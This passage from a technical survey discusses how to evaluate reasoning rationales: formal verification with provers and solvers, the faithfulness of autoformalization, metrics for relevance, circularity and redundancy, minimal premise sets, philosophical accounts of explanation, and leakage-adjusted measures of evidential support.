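The rise from 41 to 95 per cent is useful to anyone who wants a better dataset. But only the 41 per cent is relevant for evaluating a rationale, because the other explanations passed after a language model had changed them. A rationale that needed five rounds of rewriting was not valid as first written, at least in translation. We can also infer little from the final text about the reasoning of whoever wrote the first version.

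The system also keeps *h* fixed and rewrites the reasons until they prove it, and the prover does not test whether the new sentences are true. Quan and colleagues had people check the explanations rewritten by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for false sentences. They found none in e-SNLI or WorldTree. In QASC, one explanation from each model contained a false sentence (1 of 44 and 1 of 55). Most of the errors came from over-generalising, as in the statement that all tetrapods have four limbs, which wrongly includes snakes. A few explanations, mainly in WorldTree, only repeated or paraphrased the premise and conclusion.

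These results are reassuring only for correct answers, because the datasets contain no others. If *p* is true and *h* is false, every valid argument from *p* to *h* needs at least one false premise. If a system rewrote the rationale for a wrong prediction until it passed the validity check, the result would therefore always contain a false sentence, which might not have been in the original. It is safer to leave the rationale unchanged and report the missing premises, which in the park example are that men and women are people and that the park is outside.

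### VeriCoT

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to chain-of-thought reasoning. Its program, VeriCoT, translates one step at a time into a formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the step follows from the statements accepted so far. If it doesn't, a language model looks in the question, a source document or common sense for a premise that would make it follow.

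In their example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The context is that he was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. Under the rule in the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. VeriCoT checks four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent. VeriCoT has not accepted anything yet, so it takes the same statement from the question as a premise.
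2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. His year of birth does not give his age without a further rule. VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*) for every person *x* and year *y*, and 2023 − 2005 is 18.
3. A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's more generous rule, which VeriCoT adds as a premise.
4. Charlie qualifies. This follows from the earlier steps without a new premise.

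The result is a proof and a list of three premises, each labelled with its source, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see what to check.

A step can fail in three ways. It is a contradiction if the accepted statements entail that it is false. For example, step 4 would be a contradiction if it were "Charlie does not qualify." A step is ungrounded if the program finds no acceptable premise that entails it, as would happen with step 3 if the document did not contain that rule. A step is untranslatable if the program cannot express it in its logic.

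Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would treat "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction, but by their own definitions the step is ungrounded. The premise about ages sets only an upper limit, and someone who is at most 18 can also be at most 15. Refuting the step would also require a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least *y* − birthYear(*x*) − 1. The difference matters because an ungrounded step may still be true, whereas a contradiction means that the step or something accepted earlier is false.

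VeriCoT was tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an old model now, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small artificial sets of facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains tax-law cases. All figures in the table are percentages. Those for failing chains follow from the published pass rates and the overall accuracy, which was 75.8 per cent on ProofWriter, 81.4 per cent on BioASQ and 80.0 per cent on SARA.

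| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chains that pass | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Correct answers among passing chains | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Correct answers among failing chains | 61 | 80 | 79 |
| Chains that pass with no added premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The second row, which the paper calls "precision", measures whether the final answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was. Passing the check is a strong sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter but a weak one on BioASQ, where chains that fail are almost as likely to end in the correct answer as chains that pass.

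The last row shows that hardly any chain passes without the added premises, even though this version of the test only required steps taken from the document or from common sense to be consistent with the rest. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a rationale contains an error. An ungrounded step, the most common kind of failure, may lack support, or the language model may have failed to supply the premise or mistranslated the step. A chain can also pass because of a bad premise. When another language model judged the common-sense premises in the tax cases, it found only 83.9 per cent of them acceptable.

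Feng and colleagues also sent the errors back to the model and had it revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the pass rate of the reasoning rose from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent.

### Proving the formula instead of the sentence

The main limit of all these systems is that a proof shows only that the translated argument is valid, and the translation may be wrong. Suppose a rationale reads "Some turbines on this site repaid their energy. Turbine 7 is on this site. So turbine 7 repaid its energy." If the translation has "every" in place of "some", the prover will find a proof even though the rationale's own argument is invalid.

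*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls it silent correction when translation turns an invalid step into a true formula, and error induction when it turns a valid step into a false one. Any other change of meaning is called semantic drift. Silent correction is especially harmful when the purpose is to find bad reasoning, because steps that should fail the check pass it.

To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false. Eight language models translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute each translation. A provable translation of a false step must be unfaithful, so the test needs no reference translations. It does require the altered steps to be false, and three language models judged that 97.8 per cent of them were.

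In one case, a step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a 45 to a 51. The translator Kimina correctly treated *x* as a real number in the original step, but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions became contradictory and the false conclusion became provable. Trying to prove "False" from these assumptions would catch this error, but the same check would not catch a translation that restored the 45.

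All four smaller models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also silently corrected errors most often on the three harder of the four datasets. The four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce provable statements also teaches it to repair false ones. When a simple program altered the steps instead of GPT-5.2, about 9 to 11 per cent more of Goedel's translations of altered steps on the harder datasets were provable. They think cruder errors are easier to notice and correct, although the simple program also sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

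One step in Faithful-Refiner can silently correct a rationale's mistakes. After the translation, a language model checks words like "all" and "some" in the formulas against its knowledge of the world, so that the system does not assume that all animals are mammals. But if a rationale states that all animals are mammals, a faithful translation must keep the mistake. Removing this step changed the final number of verified explanations by at most 3 in 100 with DeepSeek-V3, while errors with "all" and "some" rose by 6 to 10 percentage points in a sample that people checked. A verification system's success rate can therefore stay almost the same while its translations get worse.

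### Checking the translation

One way to test a translation without a reference is to translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a language model turn a legal rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. They used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Between 44.7 and 67.1 per cent of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the rule set.

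They then repaired the failed translations and used an NLI model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. They counted a rule as drifted if the model labeled the two versions unrelated or contradictory. Rules that still failed the round trip drifted 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed. In total, 23 of the 75 rules that failed had drifted, compared with 57 of the 378 that passed. Rules that failed were therefore more likely to have drifted, but most of the rules that drifted had passed. Some of those 57 may not have drifted, since legal English is hard for NLI models to classify.

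The round trip can also miss errors. If the first translation drops a condition, the English reconstruction will lack it too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match even though neither matches the law. Silent correction can go undetected in the same way, because once a false sentence has become a true formula, the later translations can be accurate. A failed check doesn't show that the first translation was wrong, since the error may have occurred on the way back.

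*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations into logic without using a language model as the judge. Its program derives a sentence's possible meanings from a large handwritten grammar of English, and a solver checks whether the proposed formula is equivalent to any of them. The ambiguous sentence "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same book, and the program accepts a translation of either meaning. It rejects a formula only after a complete search has found no match among the meanings it can handle. If the search is incomplete, it gives no verdict.

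They tested it on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which contained one planted error. The program classified all of them correctly. Of the three small language models used as judges, the best accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct formulas but detected only 49.9 per cent of the errors. A round-trip check, by contrast, accepted just 0.9 per cent of the correct formulas. When the same small models translated the long sentences, 23.1 per cent of their 3,000 translations matched the reference, compared with 66.1 to 73.6 per cent on three standard benchmarks. Larger models would presumably do better.

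Clark and Katz then let a reasoning program answer questions only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5 per cent of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7 per cent on PrOntoQA and 70.2 per cent on RuleTaker. These benchmarks use simple, regular sentences, and the program needed translation rules adapted to each benchmark. FOL-Proof would probably certify fewer of the sentences in an ordinary fact-checking rationale.

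A grammar can also permit a meaning that no reader would choose. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted a sentence like "Some turbine is not white" translated as "It is not the case that some turbine is white", which means that no turbine is white. Such a certificate guarantees that the grammar allows the translation, but the writer may have meant something else.

Mei and Douglas combine several imperfect checks. They have language models judge each formal statement directly and by back-translation, test equations numerically at sample points, and look for proofs that would work with any conclusion. On 471 statements about mathematical functions, 5 of the 105 that passed the combined checks were wrong (4.8 per cent), compared with 28 of the 178 that passed when GPT-5.5 was the only judge (15.7 per cent). However, the combined checks also flagged 45.1 per cent of the correct statements, compared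 with 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. Few sentences in a fact-checking rationale can be tested numerically, so less of this method would apply there.

### From the solver's result back to prose

In many systems, a language model reports the solver's result to the reader, and it can report the result backwards even when the translation and proof are correct. To test an argument, the solver checks whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. The output "unsatisfiable" means that they cannot, so the argument is valid, but the word is easy to misread as a failure.

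Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this last stage narration and point out that a solver's certificate does not cover it. They gave five small open models logical formulas with the solver's verified result and asked them to state the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, four models always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Reversals were much more common when the input contained text intended to mislead the model.

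Their remedy is to have an ordinary program derive the answer from the solver's result by a fixed rule, which eliminates such reversals. VeriCoT could report its verdicts and the three types of error in this way. A prose explanation of why a step failed would still need a language model, and it could contain errors that the experiment did not measure, such as describing an ungrounded step as false.

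## Relevance, redundancy and circularity

Adding an irrelevant premise to a valid argument leaves it valid. An argument is also valid if its conclusion is one of its premises, because every statement entails itself. Checking validity therefore doesn't reveal irrelevance or circular reasoning. Kotonya and Toni define four more properties of deductive explanations to address these faults. As before, *P* contains the propositions, *R* contains the arrows between them, and *ŷ* is the prediction.

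- Non-circularity (Definition 6): no chain of arrows leads from a proposition back to itself.
- Strong relevance (Definition 7): every proposition in *P* has an arrow to *ŷ*.
- Weak relevance (Definition 8): from every proposition in *P*, a chain of arrows leads to *ŷ*.
- Non-redundancy (Definition 9): if we remove any proposition other than *ŷ*, along with its arrows, the remainder no longer explains the prediction.

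### Circles

Suppose a rationale says that a post is accurate because its author is reliable, and that the author is reliable because the post is accurate. Each claim is used to support the other, so the rationale is circular and violates Definition 6.

The definition works only if each proposition appears once in the graph. If the rationale ends with "so the post gets its facts right" and the extraction program treats this as a third proposition, the arrows form a straight line from "accurate" through "reliable" to "gets its facts right". An evaluator must therefore merge propositions with the same meaning before looking for circles.

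The relation also needs a direction. Kotonya and Toni allow *R* to mean that two propositions have something in common, but that relation is symmetric. If the first daffodil premise has something in common with the second, there are arrows both ways, which make a circle. Definition 6 suits relations like "is a reason for", where an arrow back would be a mistake.

### Relevance and the conclusion

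Kotonya and Toni turn the two kinds of relevance into scores:

Rel_strong = (1/*N*) Σ is_relation(*p*ᵢ, *ŷ*)

Rel_weak = (1/*N*) Σ path(*p*ᵢ, *ŷ*)

Here *N* is the number of propositions, is_relation is 1 if there is an arrow from *p*ᵢ to *ŷ*, and path is 1 if there is a chain of arrows. Both functions are 0 otherwise.

In the daffodil chain *p*₁ → *p*₂ → *p*₃, the claim *p*₃ stands for the prediction, since the verdict is that the claim is true. Only *p*₂ has an arrow to *p*₃, so strong relevance is 1/3. Weak relevance is 2/3 if a path needs at least one arrow, because only *p*₁ and *p*₂ then have paths to *p*₃. It is 1 if *p*₃ also counts as having a path to itself.

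Neither reading of "path" works for both weak relevance and circularity. If a path can have no arrows, every proposition has a path to itself, so every explanation is circular under Definition 6. If a path needs at least one arrow, weak relevance requires a path from the conclusion to itself, which also makes the explanation circular.

On any reading of strong relevance, no deductive explanation can be both strongly relevant and non-circular. The property applies to every proposition in *P*, including *ŷ*, so *ŷ* must have an arrow to itself. Leaving the prediction implicit doesn't help, because *R* only connects members of *P* and no arrow could then reach *ŷ*.

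The fix is to exclude *ŷ* from the propositions that need an arrow or a path, as Definition 9 already does, and to average over the other *N* − 1. The table compares the scores for the original chain and the corrected argument, in which both premises point to the claim. It also includes the redundancy score RED, explained below.

| Score | Original chain | Corrected argument |
|---|---|---|
| Strong relevance, as defined | 1/3 | 2/3 |
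| Strong relevance, without the conclusion | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weak relevance, as defined | 1 or 2/3 | 1 or 2/3 |
| Weak relevance, without the conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| RED, all propositions from the input | 0 | 0 |
| RED, one premise from background knowledge | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Even after the repair, strong relevance penalises any argument that goes through an intermediate conclusion, because some premises then point to that conclusion instead of the final one. Strong relevance suits a short list of separate reasons. Weak relevance is more widely useful, but it depends on who draws the arrows. "Daffodils are yellow" becomes weakly relevant if someone links it to "daffodils are perennial", and that link is correct if *R* means sharing an entity.

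### Redundancy as defined and as measured

Definition 9 seems to require that each proposition be necessary. But Kotonya and Toni add that, in practice, what is left after removing a proposition fails to explain the prediction only if it lacks *ŷ* or contains nothing from the input. The test never removes *ŷ*, so only the second condition matters.

On this reading, any explanation with two or more premises is redundant. At least one proposition must come from the input. If that proposition is a premise, we can delete a different premise, and what remains still contains an element of the input and the prediction. If it is the claim, which stands for the prediction, we can delete any premise. The corrected daffodil argument is therefore redundant, although its conclusion does not follow without both premises.

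The metric for redundancy measures something else:

RED(**E**) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ ∈ **X**) · (*p*ᵢ ∈ *G*_R)

A proposition improves the explanation's score if it comes from the input **X** and belongs to the connected graph *G*_R. The best score is 0, which means no redundancy. The daffodil chain scores 0 if both premises come from the evidence and the claim counts as input. If the claim counts only as the prediction, the chain scores 1/3. An explanation that is redundant under Definition 9 can therefore get the metric's best score.

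Suppose the evidence says that daffodils are perennial but not how long perennials live, and the model adds a premise about their lifespan from general knowledge. RED rises to 1/3, even though the added premise connects the evidence to the claim. If the evidence also mentions that daffodils are yellow, and the rationale repeats this with an arrow to "daffodils are perennial", the repeated sentence adds no penalty. RED measures how much of an explanation comes from the input, yet Kotonya and Toni explicitly allow explanations to include other material.

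### Minimal sets of premises

A better test of redundancy is whether the conclusion still follows without the premise. *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (2013) uses Besnard and Hunter's definition of an argument, which includes this test. An argument is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of formulas and α is the claim. Φ must be consistent and entail α, and no proper subset of Φ may entail α.

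To test whether a smaller set of premises entails the conclusion, we can remove the premises one at a time instead of testing every subset. This is enough because if a smaller set entails the conclusion, so does any larger set that contains it. Ten premises require twelve prover checks: one for whether they are consistent, one for whether they entail the conclusion, and ten for whether they still do without each premise.

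The redundancy test is informative only if the argument is valid to begin with. In "Turbines are white, so daffodils are perennial", removing the premise doesn't leave a valid argument, but the argument was already invalid with the premise included. The test should also apply only to the starting premises. An intermediate conclusion follows from the premises before it, so removing it never makes a valid argument invalid, but a reader may need it to understand the argument.

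A proof can show which premises it used. When the provers in Faithful-Refiner succeed, the proof refers to the explanation's sentences by labels such as "explanation_1", and the program deletes any sentence whose label does not appear. Quan and colleagues call the remaining sentences the minimal set, but a proof can use a premise that the conclusion does not require. Take the premises "Turbine 7 is Danish and has repaid its energy" and "Every Danish turbine has repaid its energy." A prover could use the first to establish that turbine 7 is Danish, then apply the second to conclude that it has repaid its energy. That proof uses both premises, although the first already states the conclusion.

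*Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) distinguishes between an argument that uses all its premises and one whose set of premises is minimal. In ASPIC+, a formal system for building arguments from premises and rules, every premise of an argument must be used to derive the conclusion, but the set of premises need not be minimal.

*Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) describes a way to find a minimal set of axioms from which a conclusion follows. The program removes each axiom in turn and leaves it out if the conclusion still follows. Researchers who study ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject, call the resulting set a "justification".

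There may be several justifications for one conclusion. Consider four premises for the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years:

1. Daffodils are perennial.
2. Perennial plants live for at least three years.
3. One daffodil in the botanic garden is five years old.
4. Daffodils are yellow.

One minimal set consists of premises 1 and 2, and another consists of premise 3 alone. If the program tries to remove the premises in the order given, it keeps only premise 3. In reverse order, it keeps premises 1 and 2.

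The number of minimal sets can grow quickly. If an argument has ten links and the text states each link in two ways, either of which is enough, its 20 premises yield 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal sets. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) gives algorithms for finding the intersection and union of the minimal sets without listing them all. The intersection contains the premises that belong to every minimal set, and the union contains those that belong to at least one.

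In the daffodil example, the intersection of the minimal arguments is empty, so each premise is redundant by the removal test, although deleting all four would leave no argument. The union of the minimal arguments contains the first three premises, which are replaceable. The fourth, "Daffodils are yellow", contributes to no minimal argument, so it is the only one an evaluator should call irrelevant.

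*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) includes a test in which language models must pick out the union of the justifications, meaning every axiom that belongs to at least one justification, from a list that also contains irrelevant axioms. When the axioms are written in ordinary English, the models' derivation steps can no longer be automatically checked for correctness.

### Why keep a second reason

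If a premise might be false, a second, independent reason is valuable. If two reasons each have a 20 per cent chance of resting on a false premise, and those chances are independent, both fail only 4 per cent of the time. A reader who doubts that perennials live for three years can still accept the reason that cites the daffodil in the botanic garden.

Kotonya and Toni's framework treats a second reason as support when the explanation is argumentative. The two arguments against the King living in the White House support each other by accrual, though either alone would refute the claim. If we write the same reasons as a deductive explanation, the removal test marks both as redundant.

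A paraphrase gives no such protection. If "daffodils are perennial" is false, so is "plants of the narcissus genus come back every year". Minimal sets do not distinguish a paraphrase from an independent reason, because both are replaceable. An evaluator has to ask whether one statement could be false without the other, for example because one comes from a botany textbook and the other from a garden's records.

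### Deductions that do not explain

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event scientifically is to deduce its description from true premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they also required at least one premise to be a law of nature without which the deduction would be invalid. This is a rule against redundancy that applies only to laws. For example, we can explain where Mars is on a given night by deducing its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities. Hempel thought the deduction gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

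Two counterexamples show that a deduction can meet the conditions without explaining anything. In the first, a 10-metre flagpole stands in sunlight, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. That deduction is just as valid, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

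Wesley Salmon's counterexample has two premises: all males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a male who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones fails to get pregnant. Both premises are true and the conclusion requires both, but the pills are irrelevant to why Jones doesn't get pregnant.

None of the properties discussed so far rules out either case. Both deductions are coherent, valid and non-circular, every premise is linked to the conclusion, and none is redundant. Non-circularity would rule out the flagpole deduction only if the same rationale also explained the shadow by the height of the pole. If *R* meant "causes", the arrow from the shadow to the pole would be wrong, but we would know this from how shadows work, not from the shape of the graph.

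Minimal sets come closer to exposing the fault in Salmon's example. If we split the second premise into "Jones is male" and "Jones takes the pills", and add "No male gets pregnant", the conclusion follows without any premise that mentions pills. But the original premises form another minimal set, so the pills count as replaceable rather than irrelevant under the definition above. The method also depends on someone thinking to add the more general law.

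Salmon proposed a test based on probability instead. A factor is statistically relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome within the group in question. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. The test rules out the pill explanation but not the flagpole one, because statistical relevance is symmetric. A pole's height changes the probability of each shadow length, and vice versa. The test also needs facts about a population, which a rationale may not contain.

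How much this matters depends on what the rationale is for. A fact-checker could well cite the shadow as excellent evidence for the claim "This flagpole is 10 metres tall". The shadow gives a reason to believe the claim but doesn't explain why it is true. A rationale meant to explain why a turbine collapsed or why a patient recovered has to give the reasons it happened. Salmon drew a similar contrast, writing that "irrelevancies [are] harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Even in an argument, though, the premise about the pills could mislead a reader into thinking that men need them.

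Some explanations contain no visible deduction. In Michael Scriven's example, someone says that bumping a desk with his knee caused an inkwell to tip over. Hempel replied that the word "caused" implicitly refers to a law connecting such impacts with such spills. This treats the explanation as an enthymeme, which raises the usual difficulty of deciding which premise the speaker left out.

### Scoring the steps of a reasoning trace

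Most measures of padding in reasoning traces work without premises in logical form. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates repetition, where a step paraphrases an earlier one, from redundancy, where a step gives information that the answer does not require. Its metrics turn each step into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. If *c* is the highest cosine similarity between any step and an earlier one, the repetition score is (1 − *c*)/2. An exact duplicate gives *c* = 1 and the worst score, 0.

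The redundancy score is based on the step least similar to anything in a human-written solution, so it penalises a correct solution that takes a different approach. The informativeness score averages how closely the steps match the problem's sentences and how closely those sentences match the steps, so a model that just copies the problem gets a perfect score.

In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) instead measured how much each step raises the probability a language model assigns to the answer, given the steps before it. They scored each chain by its least informative step. They then planted faults in human-written reasoning chains and calculated how well each metric's scores separated the faulty chains from the sound ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The table gives the best ROSCOE result for each fault.

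| Planted fault | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrase | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Similarity works best for detecting exact copies, and a step's effect on the answer works better for detecting irrelevant sentences. But requiring every step to raise the probability of the answer would be too strict, since only 72.7 per cent of the sound chains met this rule, as did 35 to 39 per cent of the chains with a planted fault. One likely reason sound chains fail is that they contain linked premises. For example, "Daffodils are perennial" may contribute little until the next sentence gives the life span of perennials. When Prasad and colleagues required a gain only over each run of three steps, 92.0 per cent of the sound chains passed, but so did more than 80 per cent of the faulty ones.

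Models that score reasoning step by step often miss redundant steps. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert faults into correct mathematical solutions, then tested process reward models, which are trained to judge individual steps. On a scale of 0 to 100, the open models averaged 50.5 for detecting redundant steps and 52.9 for circular ones, compared with 61.5 for factual errors. People scored 80.2 on redundancy and 81.7 on circularity. The benchmark counts reasoning as circular if it loops back to an earlier step. This is broader than Definition 6, because a solution can return to a result it has already proved without using that result to prove itself.

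In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) found the same weakness with simpler faults. They added duplicated, paraphrased, circular and irrelevant steps to solutions of school mathematics problems, and split some steps into needlessly small ones. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 84 per cent of the exact duplicates and 87 per cent of the circular steps. ReasonEval-34B, which has a separate score for redundancy, accepted 78 per cent of the duplicates but only 3 per cent of the irrelevant steps.

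Lee and Yu's own metric, CAID, combines a step's similarity to the previous step and to the question with measures of how predictable its wording is and how much it changes the context. It flagged all of the duplicates and all but 2 per cent of the circular steps, but it also flagged about half of the original human-written steps. Of these 11,899 steps, it marked 184 for deletion and the rest for merging with neighbouring steps. For example, it would merge a step that restates a calculated value of 4 as "Ticket is $4".

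Such restatements can be useful. Lee and Yu deleted the steps that seemed to make little progress and had a model answer from the shortened text, and its accuracy fell by 5.38 percentage points. When they had a language model merge such steps instead, the text became 31 to 53 per cent shorter on three benchmarks, and accuracy changed by less than one point. Some repetition evidently helps by connecting one calculation to the next.

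### How much of a trace the answer needs

One can also cut a trace short and check whether the model still answers correctly. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines *k*\* as the smallest number of opening steps after which a model, forced to stop reasoning, answers correctly. For a trace of *N* steps, redundancy is 1 − *k*\*/*N*, so a model that needs only the first two of ten steps has a redundancy of 0.8. Across four reasoning models and two mathematical benchmarks, average redundancy ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the correct traces.

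This measures what the model needs to produce the answer, which may be much less than a reader needs to check it. A model that has learned how long daffodils live can answer after a first step that only restates the question, and every premise that follows then counts as redundant. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same opening steps, redundancy was between 31 and 60 per cent. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it fell from about 91 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on which model reads the steps. Zhai and colleagues also describe a test that deletes one step at a time, which is closer to the removal test for premises.

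*Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) divides a trace at the first sentence that contains the correct answer. Everything after that sentence counts as external redundancy, which the paper measures as a share of the whole response. Trial and error before the answer counts as part of the reasoning, and the paper analyses it separately. Both methods require the correct answer, so they suit benchmarks better than new claims.

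Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, come closest to looking for a minimal argument. They have GPT-5 divide a trace into steps, give repeated steps the same label, and mark which steps correct, check or replace others. A program then builds a graph and lists the paths to a correct answer from shortest to longest. GPT-5 reads them in that order until it finds one from which the answer follows. The redundancy ratio is (|*V*| − *L*)/|*V*|, where |*V*| is the number of steps in the graph and *L* is the number in that path. Among 21 models tested on 896 questions, the ratio ranged from 0.333 for Gemini-3-Pro to 0.865 for Qwen3-Max, neither of which is now its developer's newest model.

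The shortest path leaves out any check that confirmed an earlier step, so a trace with such a check scores worse than one without it. The proof does not need the check, but whoever wrote the trace could not have known beforehand that the check would find no error.

People disagree about which steps are necessary, even when a rationale contains no checks or mistakes. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* gives an example from WorldTree: "A part of something is present in that something." One group of researchers annotated such steps as necessary, and another as unnecessary.

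## Degrees of evidential support

A rationale can support an answer without entailing it. If two reporters at a council meeting write that the mayor resigned, she probably did, though both could be wrong. Their reports still support that conclusion much better than an argument from her star sign would. A measure of evidential support grades such rationales by how far they raise the probability of the answer. Entailment is the limiting case, in which the probability reaches 1.

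### Support and final probability

Evidence can raise the probability of a claim without making the claim probable. Suppose 1 per cent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. Of 10,000 patients, 90 sick ones and 891 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 to about 9 per cent. The result strongly supports the claim that the patient has the disease, even though that claim is still probably false. Someone who looked only at the final probability would think the positive result was a good reason to believe the patient is healthy, because that is still 91 per cent probable, when in fact the result counts against it.

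The usual measure, which *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* describes, is conditional information:

log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*) − log *g*′(*a* | *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *t* the rationale and *a* the answer. Model *g* predicts the answer from the question and the rationale, and model *g*′ predicts it from the question alone. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability. If a question has four options and the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.80, the score is log₂(0.80/0.25), or about 1.68 bits. If the rationale instead lowers it to 0.10, the score is about −1.32 bits.

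Subtracting the baseline does not change how we rank rationales for the same answer to the same question, since they all share the same baseline. It matters when we compare rationales across questions, because a rationale can score low only because the answer was already probable without it. If *g*′ already gives the answer a probability of 0.98, even a perfect rationale can add only 0.03 bits. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the prompt contains a cue such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. With the cue, most reasoning traces contained no step that made a lasting difference to the outcome, whereas without it they typically contained at least one.

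### Label leakage

The rationale "The answer is B" raises the probability of B from 0.25 to nearly 1 and scores nearly 2 bits, the maximum for this question because a probability cannot exceed 1. A text without any reasons therefore scores higher than every rationale that leaves more doubt, which researchers call label leakage.

Discarding rationales that leak the answer would leave very few. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether T5, an early language model, could predict the answer from a human explanation alone. It succeeded for about 85 per cent of the explanations in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent of those in e-SNLI. They do not regard this as a fault in the explanations. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is still a reason for the label "contradiction", even though it makes the label easy to guess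 without seeing the two sentences about a dog that it explains.

Their metric, LAS, controls for leakage instead of forbidding it. It uses a simulator, a model trained to predict another model's outputs (its use as a test of faithfulness is a separate matter), and has three steps:

1. Give each item 1 if adding the explanation turns the simulator's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
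2. Put the item in the leaking group if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, and in the non-leaking group if it cannot.
3. Average the scores within each group, then take the plain average of the two results.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and 30 of those help while none mislead. Of the ten that don't leak, one helps and two mislead. The group averages are 0.33 and −0.10, so LAS is about 0.12, compared with 0.29 if we ignored the groups. Because LAS weights both groups equally, the ten non-leaking explanations affect the score as much as the 90 leaking ones, which makes it unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If they all leak, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

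*REV* (Chen, Brahman et al., 2022) changes the baseline. It turns the question and answer into a vacuous rationale *b*, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and measures what the real rationale *t* adds to it: log *g*(*a* | *t*, *b*) − log *g*′(*a* | *b*). A rationale that only repeats the answer should then add nothing. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with fuller explanations than CoS-E, REV ranked four kinds of rationale in the same order as human raters, and LAS did not. But *RORA* (Jiang, Lu et al., 2024) points out that if *b* gives the answer away completely, *g*′ already assigns it a probability of 1, so even a good rationale can add nothing.

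RORA tries to make the evaluator ignore leaked wording:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Jiang and colleagues assume that it is too simple to follow reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably shortcuts such as "the answer is True".
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the rest unchanged.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, always with the original answer as the target, and incurs a penalty if it relies on features that work in one version but not in another.

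The final score is again the gain in log probability over a model given only the question. Jiang and colleagues tried it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. When the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table compares such lists with texts that leak the answer. A good metric should give the first two columns similar scores, well above the last two.

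| Metric | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restated question and answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional information | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

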